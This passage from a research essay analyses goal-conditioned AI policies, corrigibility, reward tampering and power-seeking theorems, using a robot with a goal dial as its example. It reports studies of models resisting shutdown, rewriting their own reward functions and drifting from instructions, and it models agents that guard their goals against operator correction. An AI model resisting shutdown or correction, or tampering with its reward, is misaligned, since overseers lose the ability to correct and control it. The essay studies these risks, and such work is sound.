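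The prompt probably gave o3 and GPT-5 the goal of finishing the problems, and the further instruction overrode it. A single instruction would be unlikely to remove nearly all the effects of a strong standing desire to keep running. Grok 4 is harder to interpret, because its rate of shutdown resistance was still 67% after a clearer instruction and fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over everything else. Some of the resistance may have come from confusion. Thorstad reports that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next task.

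### Whether the meta-goal is a desire or a rule

The robot might have a meta-goal even if, with its dial at "red", it works out its route without representing its instruction as something to satisfy. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Backgrounding Desire* (1990) that a desire can explain an action without figuring in the person's deliberation. For instance, someone who gives to famine relief may think only about the people who need food, but their desire to help still explains why those thoughts led them to give. Similarly, a desire to satisfy instructions could explain why the dial affects the robot, even if nothing in the network represents that desire.

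But we could invent a background desire to explain almost any regular behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* describes a spreadsheet with the rule that the values in column B are twice those in column A. If someone types 4 into the first cell of column A, the program puts 8 into the first cell of column B, and we don't need to add that it wants column B to be twice column A. The robot may follow its dial in the same way, using a rule that turns the input "red" into the goal of reaching the red room.

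There doesn't have to be a desire behind this rule. If the robot needed a desire as its reason for following every rule, there would be an infinite regress. Suppose the robot wants to follow the dial and sees that it is set to "red". To get from there to the goal of reaching the red room, it needs another rule, which tells it to adopt goals that would satisfy its desires. If that rule also needs a desire behind it, such as a desire to satisfy its desires, the robot needs a further rule to act on that desire, and so on.

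Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The Tortoise then asks for another premise saying that the conclusion follows from all of these, and keeps asking, so they never reach the conclusion. A reasoner has to draw the conclusion at some point without a further premise, just as an agent has to follow a rule at some point without a further desire.

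The regress shows that some rules have no desire behind them, but it doesn't show that following the dial is one of them. The robot could have a real desire to satisfy its instructions and a basic rule for acting on its desires. If positing that desire predicts nothing beyond what the dial-following rule already predicts, the dial-following rule alone is the simpler explanation.

Sometimes a desire does predict more than a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if wanting to do something were just a tendency to do it, people who stutter would want to stutter, so the more careful theory requires a disposition to take whatever actions one believes will bring about the result. Suppose dirt covers the dial. A robot that wants to satisfy its instruction has a reason to wipe the dial or ask someone how it is set, whereas a robot that only follows a rule about what it sees will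 do whatever that rule happens to produce for a dirty dial.

Language models often ask what an ambiguous request means, which is some evidence of a desire to satisfy it. But asking may be a habit they learned in training. The evidence would be stronger if a model found many different ways to get its instructions right, including ways that training had never rewarded. The robot model π0.5 shows much less sign of such a desire, since it usually did a task after being told not to.

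The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds a less common theory of desire, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The finished network no longer learns from rewards, so on this theory it would have no desires at all, even while it was finding its way to the red room. The theory might seem to support the meta-goal more directly, because the robot's learning during training depended on whether the room matched the dial, which suggests that the robot desires a match. But the training program, not the network, checked for a match.

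### The argument that it is only a tool

If the robot follows its dial because of a rule, and has no goal while it waits, the case for the tool reading is good. The robot gets a goal only when somebody turns the dial, and that person chooses the goal. Rohin Shah made a related point in a note added to *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). He wrote that if agents show goal-directed behaviour because they are looking at some other agent, they are not goal-directed themselves.

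In the discussion below the post, Shah also said that the goal behind a system's behaviour doesn't have to be inside the system. For example, someone who wants to win at noughts and crosses could write a table that gives the best move in every position. The writer's goal explains why the table contains those moves, even if the table has no goal itself.

A commenter asked why "do what this other agent likes" shouldn't count as a goal. Shah broadly agreed and said he would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed". He still thought an AI pursuing other agents' goals was a meaningfully distinct case.

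Another example in the same post helps show why the tool reading goes too far. Shah compares the table with a player that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through the possible moves and assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply. The two play identically under the normal rules, but if three in a row loses instead, the minimax player still plays perfectly while the table plays terribly. For Shah, this is why the minimax player seems to be trying to win and the table doesn't.

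The rules someone gives a minimax tic-tac-toe player define what counts as winning, so in effect it has a goal-conditioned policy with the rules as its goal input. Before it receives them, it neither favors nor avoids three in a row. Once it has them, it searches for ways to win and responds to its opponent's moves, so it still plans even though its goal came from someone else.

The same holds for a robot that can plan. Once someone has turned its dial to "red", it may look for another route if a door is locked, even if that person is no longer thinking about the red room. The goal came from the user, but that doesn't show that only the user has it. People get goals from one another too. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Ben wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, a hockey team, to win. Even if a friend taught him to support the team, the desire is his.

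A defender of the tool reading could reply that Ben will go on supporting the team whatever his friend does, whereas the robot loses its goal as soon as someone turns the dial. The two goals do differ in how long they last and who controls them, and this makes "tool" a good description of the robot while it is idle. "Tool" also suits the original junction robot even when the dial is at "red", because there is little planning to explain. It fits a capable planner much less well in the middle of a task.

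A language model with a week-long task may have an occurrent goal whenever it is working on the task. If engineers switch the model off each night and have it reread its instructions from a file each morning, the network has no more of a goal overnight than an identical copy that has never received the task. The larger system, which includes the file, seems to have a standing goal, because the file remains overnight and the work will resume in the morning unless someone intervenes.

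## What each reading predicts when the goal can be changed

An agent that rereads its instructions from a file each morning may also be able to edit the file. We can give the junction robot similar control over its goal by moving its dial to the front and adding an arm, so that it can turn the dial, cover it or push people's hands away. This setup looks like a good way to distinguish the three readings.

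The two readings make different predictions, but one version of the meta-goal leads to the behaviour the family reading predicts, and ordinary training rewards every version equally.

### A dial within the robot's reach

Suppose the dial is at "red". The door to the red room often sticks, so the robot has only a 0.6 chance of getting in, whereas its chance of reaching the blue room is 0.9. It always heads for whichever room the dial currently shows. (Leave discounting and the "shutdown" setting aside for now.)

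On the family reading, the active agent is the red member policy, which values outcomes only by whether the robot ends up in the red room. Leaving the dial alone is worth 0.6, the probability of reaching that room. Turning it to "blue" is worth 0, because the blue member then takes over and moves the robot to the blue room. If someone else will turn the dial with probability q, the chance of reaching the red room falls to 0.6(1 − q), so guarding the dial is worth 0.6q. When q is one half, the red member should accept a drop of up to 30 percentage points in its chance of success to keep the dial where it is.

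With the dial at "blue", guarding is worth 0.9q. The blue member would lose more from a change because it is better at its task, so on this reading an agent's reason to resist a change grows with its competence. That reason depends on where the robot goes, not on the dial setting itself. If a "crimson" setting also sent the robot to the red room, the red member would have no reason to resist a switch to it.

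A single agent whose meta-goal is that the room should match the dial at the end of the episode would turn the dial from "red" to "blue", because this raises its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. It would also welcome other people doing so, since a probability q of that change raises its chance of success to 0.6 + 0.3q. But if the dial is at "blue", the agent has an incentive to prevent a change to "red", since preventing a change that has probability q raises its chance of success by 0.3q. If we bring back the "shutdown" setting, the agent would do best to turn its own dial to "shutdown" at the start of every episode, because the station is next to the junction and the robot never fails to reach it.

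Few people would call that following instructions. A more natural meta-goal is to satisfy the operator's current instruction, which the dial only reports. If this agent turned the dial to "blue" itself, it would go to the blue room while the operator still wanted red, which is worth 0. Suppose the operator switches to blue with probability q. Letting the operator turn the dial gives 0.6(1 − q) + 0.9q. Blocking the change gives only 0.6(1 − q), because the robot would go to the red room even when the operator wanted blue. Allowing it therefore adds 0.9q. Allowing a switch from blue to red adds 0.6q, so this agent accepts harder instructions as well as easier ones.

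This result depends on the instruction existing independently of the dial. If an instruction counted only once the operator had entered it, an agent with its dial at "blue" could keep its 0.9 chance by stopping the operator from turning the dial. If the agent instead goes by whatever the operator wants at the end, it has a reason to persuade the operator to want the blue room.

Finally, the meta-goal might be to satisfy the instruction the dial showed at the start of the episode. The last two columns of the table show how much the agent gains or loses by allowing a change with probability q, compared with preventing it.

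| What the agent wants | Leaves dial at "red" | Turns dial to "blue" | Allows "red" to "blue" | Allows "blue" to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The active member's room | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6q | −0.9q |
| The room on the dial at the start | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6q | −0.9q |
| The room on the dial at the end | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3q | −0.3q |
| The room the operator now wants | 0.6 | 0 | +0.9q | +0.6q |

A robot that resists changes to its goal dial could therefore be one member of a family of agents or a single agent that keeps following its first instruction. The experiment shows which instruction takes priority, but not how many agents there are.

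The tool reading has no row because it attributes no preference to the robot. On this reading, the robot will do whatever its training generalises to, and it might turn the dial because the dial looks like a door handle. We can still test this reading, because it implies that the robot's behaviour shouldn't depend on the numbers. If we repair the red door so that red becomes the easier task, an agent that cares about the final setting will stop turning the dial to "blue", while a robot that turns dials out of habit will continue.

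### Judging the future by the present goal or a later one

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that can alter their own reward function. They write the reward in state S_t as R(S_t; Θ), where Θ stands for settings that may change over time, much like the dial. A standard reinforcement learning agent choosing an action at time k tries to maximise

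Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

so the settings in force later determine how much later states are worth. An alternative design maximises

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

and judges the whole future by the settings in force now. The agent that cares about the dial at the end resembles the standard design, and the red member resembles the alternative.

In the paper's main example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on two special squares. A standard agent's best strategy is to make both rocks and diamonds valuable and then collect both.

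An agent that judges the future by its present reward function may do one of two things, depending on how it plans. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids both the user and the special squares and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, meaning that an agent's later choices conflict with its earlier plans. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would always pursue its present goal. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the special squares, so it gets corrected in passing and collects diamonds.

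The same distinction applies to the red member. The figure of 0 for turning the dial assumed that it foresees the blue member taking over. If it plans as if the robot would head for the red room whatever the dial showed, then leaving the dial and turning it are both worth 0.6, so it gains nothing by guarding the dial. The family reading therefore predicts a guarded dial only if the members understand what the dial does to them. Everitt and colleagues note the drawback that an agent that ignores such changes won't protect its goal from accidents either. A robot that plans this way would have no reason to intervene if a cleaner were about to knock the dial with a broom.

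According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt and other colleagues (2016) concluded that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges futures by its current utility function. An agent that judges them by its later utility function may give itself one that is easier to satisfy. An agent that uses its current function avoids this problem but may still resist an operator's correction, as the rock collector does.

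These results also assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption fails if, for example, a porter opens doors only for robots whose dials show "blue". The red member might then want to show "blue" until it is through the door. Whether turning a dial counts as tampering depends on which part of the world the designers regard as the goal specification, and Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP doesn't contain this information.

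Everitt and colleagues' "direct learning" agent resembles the robot that wants to satisfy its operator. It treats what the user does as evidence about the right reward function, so in the grid it visits the user as soon as possible. An agent that wants to know the user's wishes might still do harm, for example by interrogating someone by force to learn them. To address the problem of agents influencing those wishes, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that uses the reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. A robot of this kind gains nothing by talking its operator into choosing the blue room, because it aims for the room the operator would have chosen without the conversation.

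### Goals that accept correction

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in *Corrigibility* (2015) for agents that cooperate with correction. In Thorstad's summary of their conditions, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

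A red member that foresees the effects of a change does not tolerate correction. The agent that cares about the dial's final setting tolerates only the changes that suit it. A red member that ignores future changes tolerates any change, but has no reason to fix a loose wire behind the dial. The agent that wants to satisfy its operator would fix the wire, because otherwise it might go to the wrong room.

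In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) gives separate formal definitions of accepting goal changes and seeking them. As in the junction example, the goal is part of the state. A goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where its goal survived every authorised update. The red member fails because it guards the dial only when a change is possible. The test for tampering caps the value of any future with a changed goal at what that future would have been worth with the goal unchanged. A goal encourages tampering if the agent acts differently under this cap. For the agent that cares about the final setting, turning the dial is worth 0.6 under the cap instead of 0.9, so it no longer has a reason to turn it. The red member passes this test. Hudson also remarks that we can think of a goal update as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another,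 which is how the family reading describes every turn of the dial.

Rewarding an agent for accepting updates can make it try to bring them about, while penalising refusal can make it prevent them in some other way. Hudson's solution begins by letting the agent reject updates without penalty, so it never has to sacrifice success to prevent them another way. Suppose q is one half and covering the dial reduces success by 0.05. The red member then gets 0.6 by going ahead and rejecting changes, 0.55 by covering the dial, and 0.3 by going ahead and accepting changes. Hudson replaces the goal with one that scores each action as if the agent were rejecting updates, and adds a small bonus, say 0.01, for accepting them. Going ahead and accepting now scores 0.61, compared with 0.6 for going ahead and rejecting and at most 0.56 for covering the dial. The agent maximises this score one action at a time,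 so it has no reason to protect its future scores, although each score includes an estimate of long-term success.

Hudson tested this on agents that earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update, after which the agent would pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the modified goal came closest to the intended behaviour, which was to pick everything and accept any update that came. A large reward for being updated worked nearly as well, but agents trained that way often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went looking for supervised fruit to trigger an update.

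### Whether it is irrational to give up a goal

The predictions for the red member assume that a rational agent will try to keep its goal, a claim familiar from the argument for instrumental convergence. As *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains, a system that cares only about maximising its utility function won't knowingly alter it, because the system would then stop maximising the original function.

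Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because the failure comes only after it has given up the goal.

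A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic says Marian acts irrationally on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but passes up something she needs to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that throwing away the means to one's goal is normally irrational, but make an exception when the means thrown away is the goal itself, since the agent won't have the goal when the failure happens. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure happens.

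The critic seems to have the better argument about an agent that chooses actions by their expected success. When the red member decides whether to turn the dial, it still wants the red room, and it is choosing between an expected success of 0.6 and one of 0. However, Southan claims only that means-rationality doesn't forbid abandoning a goal, and does not offer this as a prediction of what an agent will do. Southan also agrees that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

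Other commenters suspected that the argument covers only agents that ignore the future, or agents that judge the future by whatever goal they will have then. Southan rejects both interpretations. It is hard to find a decision rule that would make an agent indifferent to losing its goal for the reason Southan gives. If the red member counts only failures that happen while it still has its goal, it should turn the dial, because it has a 0.4 chance of failure if it leaves the dial alone and none if it turns it. If it counts only successes, it should leave the dial alone. The agent that plans as if its goal will never change is indifferent, but only because it ignores the change.

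In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality favours when an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires. Since a bias isn't a requirement, this finding is compatible with much of what Southan and colleagues say.

Another gap in the usual argument may matter more in practice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will try to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. Likewise, suppose the red member also dislikes interfering with people as much as it dislikes losing 0.1 from its chance of success. It will then guard the dial only if 0.6q is more than 0.1, so q must be above about 17%.

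### Why ordinary training leaves the question open

In ordinary training the goal input stays fixed and out of the robot's reach, so the starting setting, the final setting and the setting the operator wants are always the same. A robot that cares about any one of them goes to the same room and earns the same reward. Guarding the dial is worth 0.6q to the red member, but q is zero in training, so even an agent that would fight to keep its goal never needs to. More training of this kind can make the robot better at reaching rooms, but it gives no reason to favour one row of the table over another.

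Training the robot with a dial it can turn could distinguish the two readings, but the result would depend on how the designers score each episode. Suppose the dial starts on "red" half the time and "blue" half the time. If the designers reward the robot for matching the final setting, a robot that leaves the dial alone averages 0.75 (0.6 on red and 0.9 on blue), while one that always turns it to "blue" averages 0.9. If they reward it for matching the first setting, and people sometimes turn the dial, the robot will do better if it learns to guard the dial. If they score it against a separate record of what the operator wants, it has a reason to accept the operator's changes and make none of its own.

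The training method may also matter. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that account for future goal changes. Q-learning uses the best available next action instead, even if the agent won't take it, and may produce agents that ignore such changes. This could make a difference if people sometimes turned the dial during training, but if they never did, both methods would learn from the same fixed goals.

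So we have to guess how an ordinary goal-conditioned policy will behave from what networks tend to learn when several rules fit their training equally well. Hudson thinks it is reasonable to assume short-term goals that depend only on the environment by default, and to expect long-term goals, or goals that depend on future goals, only if something in training rewards them. That suggests a robot would leave its dial alone, but Hudson presents this as a judgement about networks, not a result. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests, which its designers probably wouldn't have guessed from its training score.

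The assumption that an agent cannot change its goal also becomes less safe as agents gain access to more of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning theory places the source of reward outside the agent's environment. But the computer that stores the rewards is in the same world as a general-purpose agent, and so is a file of instructions.

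### Experiments with agents that could change their goals

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment on agents with a homeostatic reward, one for keeping some quantity near a set level. The agents could either perform their task or tamper with the reward. All 80 agents in four set-ups tampered. In two set-ups, only one agent in 40 solved the task, whereas all 40 solved it when tampering was unavailable. The best possible policy would have tampered once or twice and still reached its goal within 13 steps. The typical trained agent tampered between 39 and 173 times per episode, depending on the set-up. This only roughly fits an agent that judges the future by its later reward, because such an agent would have stopped tampering and finished the task. The results also show that calculations about ideal agents can be a poor guide to trained ones.

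These agents had learned with tampering available, so the result doesn't show what a network does when it first gets the chance. An experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024) is closer to that case. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, although nobody had trained them to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, and further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. The review describes the training as artificial, so the result shows that the disposition can arise without direct training but is weak evidence of how often it would arise in ordinary models.

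*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes the closest equivalent to giving a language model control over its own goal. Stroganov let six models rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tested new versions in trial conversations, and decided when to stop. In a third of the 54 runs, Stroganov told the model that it had no assigned goal, and in the others asked it to make itself happier or better.

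Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in all nine of its runs, usually after one to three versions, and discarded 72% of its drafts. GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts and stopped in only one of its nine runs. When Stroganov extended one of the others, GPT-4o was still rewriting its prompt after 101 versions. Its changes were often cosmetic, such as replacing "Innovative" with "Pioneering". Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts of all six models, even in the longest run.

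An agent that wanted only to satisfy its final prompt should have written one that was very easy to satisfy. A prompt that asks for honesty about uncertainty and thoughtfulness about difficult questions isn't the easiest option, so these results count somewhat against that meta-goal. They are weak evidence about goal preservation, though, because the models had no earlier prompt to defend and Stroganov had invited them to write a new one. The models also couldn't edit the instruction they were actually following, since the request to improve the prompt came in a separate message. And the analysis of values covers what the prompts say, not how the models behave under them.

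Other researchers have changed an agent's instructions and watched whether it followed the new ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language-model agents maximised profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal for the next 10. Some model families switched much more reliably than others, and the agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents pursued profit for a time and then had to return to reducing emissions. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the goal in their system prompt.

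The agents that kept seeking profit after their instructions changed may simply have continued the pattern of their earlier actions, though they could look like red members defending their goal. They had no way to prevent the change, and the 2025 study found more drift through failing to act than through acting, which fits habit better than a determined defence of the old goal. A sharper test would let an agent see that a change was coming and prevent it by giving something up. If the agent made that sacrifice more often when the change was more likely, and less often when the new goal served the old one equally well, habit would be a poor explanation.

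Some developers already let working agents edit their own instructions. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its code, prompts and identity profile. Several models review each change, and the agent can't delete or demote five core principles, one of which preserves the operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace it. The designers let the agent change most of what sets its goal but tried to keep the operator's control out of its reach, so the agent's safety depends partly on how well that protection works.

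## What the power-seeking theorems count

The argument for instrumental convergence rests partly on the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to survive and keep its options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for reinforcement learning, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to many other ways of making decisions. Both papers count goals that designers might train into a policy. A goal-conditioned policy can already pursue many goals, so we can also count the settings of its goal input, and the result then applies to a single trained network.

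Two of the junction robot's three dial settings send it away from the shutdown station, so on the family reading, most of the agents in the network avoid the station. On the single-agent reading, the theorems matter before an instruction arrives, when an agent that wants to satisfy its next instruction has a reason to keep its options open.

### Three ways for Pac-Man to end up

Turner and Tadepalli explain the idea with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent gives the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and chooses the highest. There are six ways to assign these numbers:

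| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The six rows are the orbit of the first row, meaning all the utility functions we can make by rearranging its numbers. Four of the six favour staying alive.

We can prove this without listing the rows. In any assignment that favours the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. No two of these swaps produce the same row, so each assignment that favours death has two of its own that favour survival. The same holds for any three different numbers.

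The general theorem uses the same argument. A decision-maker is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging its parameter can change its choice from A to B. Suppose n rearrangements each do this, always produce a parameter the decision-maker could have, and never produce the same parameter twice. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

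The decision-maker doesn't have to be good at getting what it wants. One that always chose the outcome with the lowest utility would also survive in four rows out of six, and one that chose at random would survive two thirds of the time. The only exception would be one that went to the ghost whatever its parameter. The decision-maker survives in most rows because there are more outcomes on the right than on the left, not because it plans to stay alive.

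The 2019 paper proves its version for optimal policies in MDPs. It compares the futures open to an agent after each of two actions, say left and right. If the futures after going right include a relabelled copy of those after going left, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function make right optimal as make left optimal. The shutdown result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. That average depends only on where the agent settles, and shutdown is one of the places it could settle, so under most rearrangements the agent does better by settling somewhere else.

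### Changing the training or changing the dial

Turner and Tadepalli state that retargetability is a property of the training process and power-seeking is a property of the trained policy. Designers retarget the process by changing the reward function used in training. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple. DQN, an early deep-learning method, couldn't learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they considered, so changing the reward could not retarget it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later method, explores far more of the temple, so changing which items earn a reward can change where its policy ends up. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable.

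The counting proof works for any parameter that meets its conditions, so with a goal-conditioned policy we can keep the weights fixed and vary the goal input. Suppose the junction robot always reaches its goal. We can write its three goals as utilities for the station, the red room and the blue room: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Swapping the first two utilities turns "shutdown" into "red", and swapping the first and third turns it into "blue". Both of these goals send the robot through the right-hand door, so two thirds of the members go right. If there were 100 rooms beyond that door, each with its own goal setting, 100 of the 101 members would go right.

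Training an ordinary policy produces one goal out of many possible ones, and the theorem is supposed to help designers guess what kind it will be. The count means something different for a goal-conditioned policy, because all its members exist in the same weights and the user chooses which one is active. If users choose "shutdown" 98% of the time, the robot will go left 98% of the time, even though most of its members go right.

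This difference affects Thorstad's objection that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. Swapping his values for the two outcomes would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more criminal rearrangements without making him much more likely to commit a crime. This is a strong objection to using the count to predict what training will produce. It is weaker when the parameter is a dial, because anyone can turn it to give the robot a rearranged goal. But people have reasons for the goals they set, so we still need to know which goals they choose.

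Going right is also a very mild form of avoiding shutdown. The red member takes that door because the red room is behind it, and would do the same if the other door didn't lead to shutdown. This doesn't imply that the red member would stop someone from turning its dial.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

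POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

V*_R(s) is the best return available from state s under the reward function R, and the expectation is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward for its current state. The factor in front rescales the result so that a reward of 1 at every future step gives a value of 1.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the place that matches its dial, and the episode no longer ends when it arrives. Suppose also that the right-hand door locks behind it and the three settings are equally likely. From the station, the robot can satisfy only "shutdown", so the station's power is 1/3. From the hall, it can satisfy "red" and "blue", so the hall's power is 2/3. From the junction, it can satisfy all three, but the coloured rooms are two steps away, so they count for only 0.9 each when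 γ is 0.9. The junction's power is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.93.

Gallow warns against reading too much into such definitions. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, in the way that free birthday candles are. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and may make other people resentful. An agent can also gain power in this second sense without anyone else losing any.

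### Waiting for an unknown instruction

Now suppose that the single-agent reading is correct and the robot wants to satisfy whatever instruction it gets next. No instruction has arrived yet. If the robot is in state s when it does arrive, its chance of success is

Σ_g p(g) · V(s, g)

where V(s, g) is the best available chance of satisfying goal g from s. This is the average of the optimal value over goals, so apart from the rescaling it is the same quantity as power. With equal odds, the hall is worth 2/3 and the station 1/3, and a robot that had to choose a door before hearing its instruction would go right. If it is free to stay at the junction, it should stay, because all three goals are still possible from there.

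Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proved a more general result. In their model, an assistant doesn't know its reward function until a person reveals it at a random time t. Until then, the assistant does best by maximising

E[ (1 − γ) Σ_{i ≤ t} γ^i R̄(s_i) + γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t) ]

Here R̄ is the average of all the reward functions the assistant might have. The first part is the reward the assistant gets by acting on its best guess, and the second is the value of being well placed when it learns the true reward function. If every state has the same average reward, only power matters. The paper compares this to an Uber driver without a passenger who waits near many likely ones, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. If the chance of learning the true reward function is the same at each step, then the higher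 that chance is, the more weight the assistant gives to its options and the less it gives to its best guess.

So an agent with this meta-goal seeks power, in the formal sense, before anyone has told it to do anything. People would often want it to. The same paper tested an agent that lost reward for changing its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. In one small grid, an ordinary agent took a shortcut that left a crate permanently stuck in a corner, while the penalised agent went around the crate. The penalised agent could still pursue the designers' true goal, and could pursue the opposite of that goal almost as well as the ordinary agent could. It also did better than the ordinary agent on 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. In another grid, where the danger was bumping into a person, it did better on only 49%.

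The paper also warns that an agent that maximises its own power may prevent people from correcting it. The formula includes only what the agent itself could achieve, so it doesn't distinguish leaving a crate alone from locking the operator out.

On the family reading, no member is active while the robot waits, so there is no agent for which the hall is better than the station. Once someone turns the dial, most members go right. On the tool reading, neither result gives the robot a preference, but a user who hasn't yet decided where to send it has a reason to keep it at the junction.

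The two main readings can even imply different routes, because the route that is better for most goals may have a lower average value across all of them. Suppose a robot can be sent to a red, blue or green room. If it goes through the lobby, it can reach any of them three steps from now. If it takes a side corridor, it can reach red or blue two steps from now, but never green. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the lobby is worth 0.73 for every goal, while the corridor is worth 0.81 for two goals and nothing for the third, an average of 0.54. Two of the three members of the family would take the corridor, but a single agent that didn't yet know its instruction would take the lobby. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives a similar case in its appendix, where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only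 a third of goals.

### How real instructions differ from random ones

All these fractions assume the goals are equally likely. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats this kind of symmetry as a way to represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants, which seems reasonable for an unknown future system. But a company that runs a goal-conditioned network can look up which instructions people give it. If 60% of the robot's instructions are "shutdown", the station has a power of 0.6 and the hall only 0.4, so a waiting robot that had to choose would go to the station. It would prefer the hall only if "shutdown" made up less than half of its instructions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of a reward function are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one.

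Tarsney uses a more general framework than the reinforcement learning papers and finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power. But he also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. A key to the east wing is more useful than a key to the west wing only if the robot is going east. A master key is useful wherever the robot is going, so Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

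The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would go there, the danger has an easy solution. If they would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

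Similarly, we can divide the robot's station into three bays, each with its own dial setting. Three of the robot's five members now go left, so most members favour shutdown. But if people ask for shutdown as often as before and spread their requests over the three bays, the hall is still worth 2/3 to a robot that is waiting for an instruction. The left-hand door is worth 1/3 if the robot can still move between bays, and less if it can't. Relabelling the dial can therefore change the share of members that favour shutdown without changing the average value of the hall, which depends on what people ask for.

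Many real instructions are also short-term, while the shutdown theorem covers agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The red member likewise goes straight through the right-hand door to the red room. Besides the bias towards preserving randomly chosen desires, Gallow finds biases towards options that leave less to chance and options that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

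### Goals that fit the training

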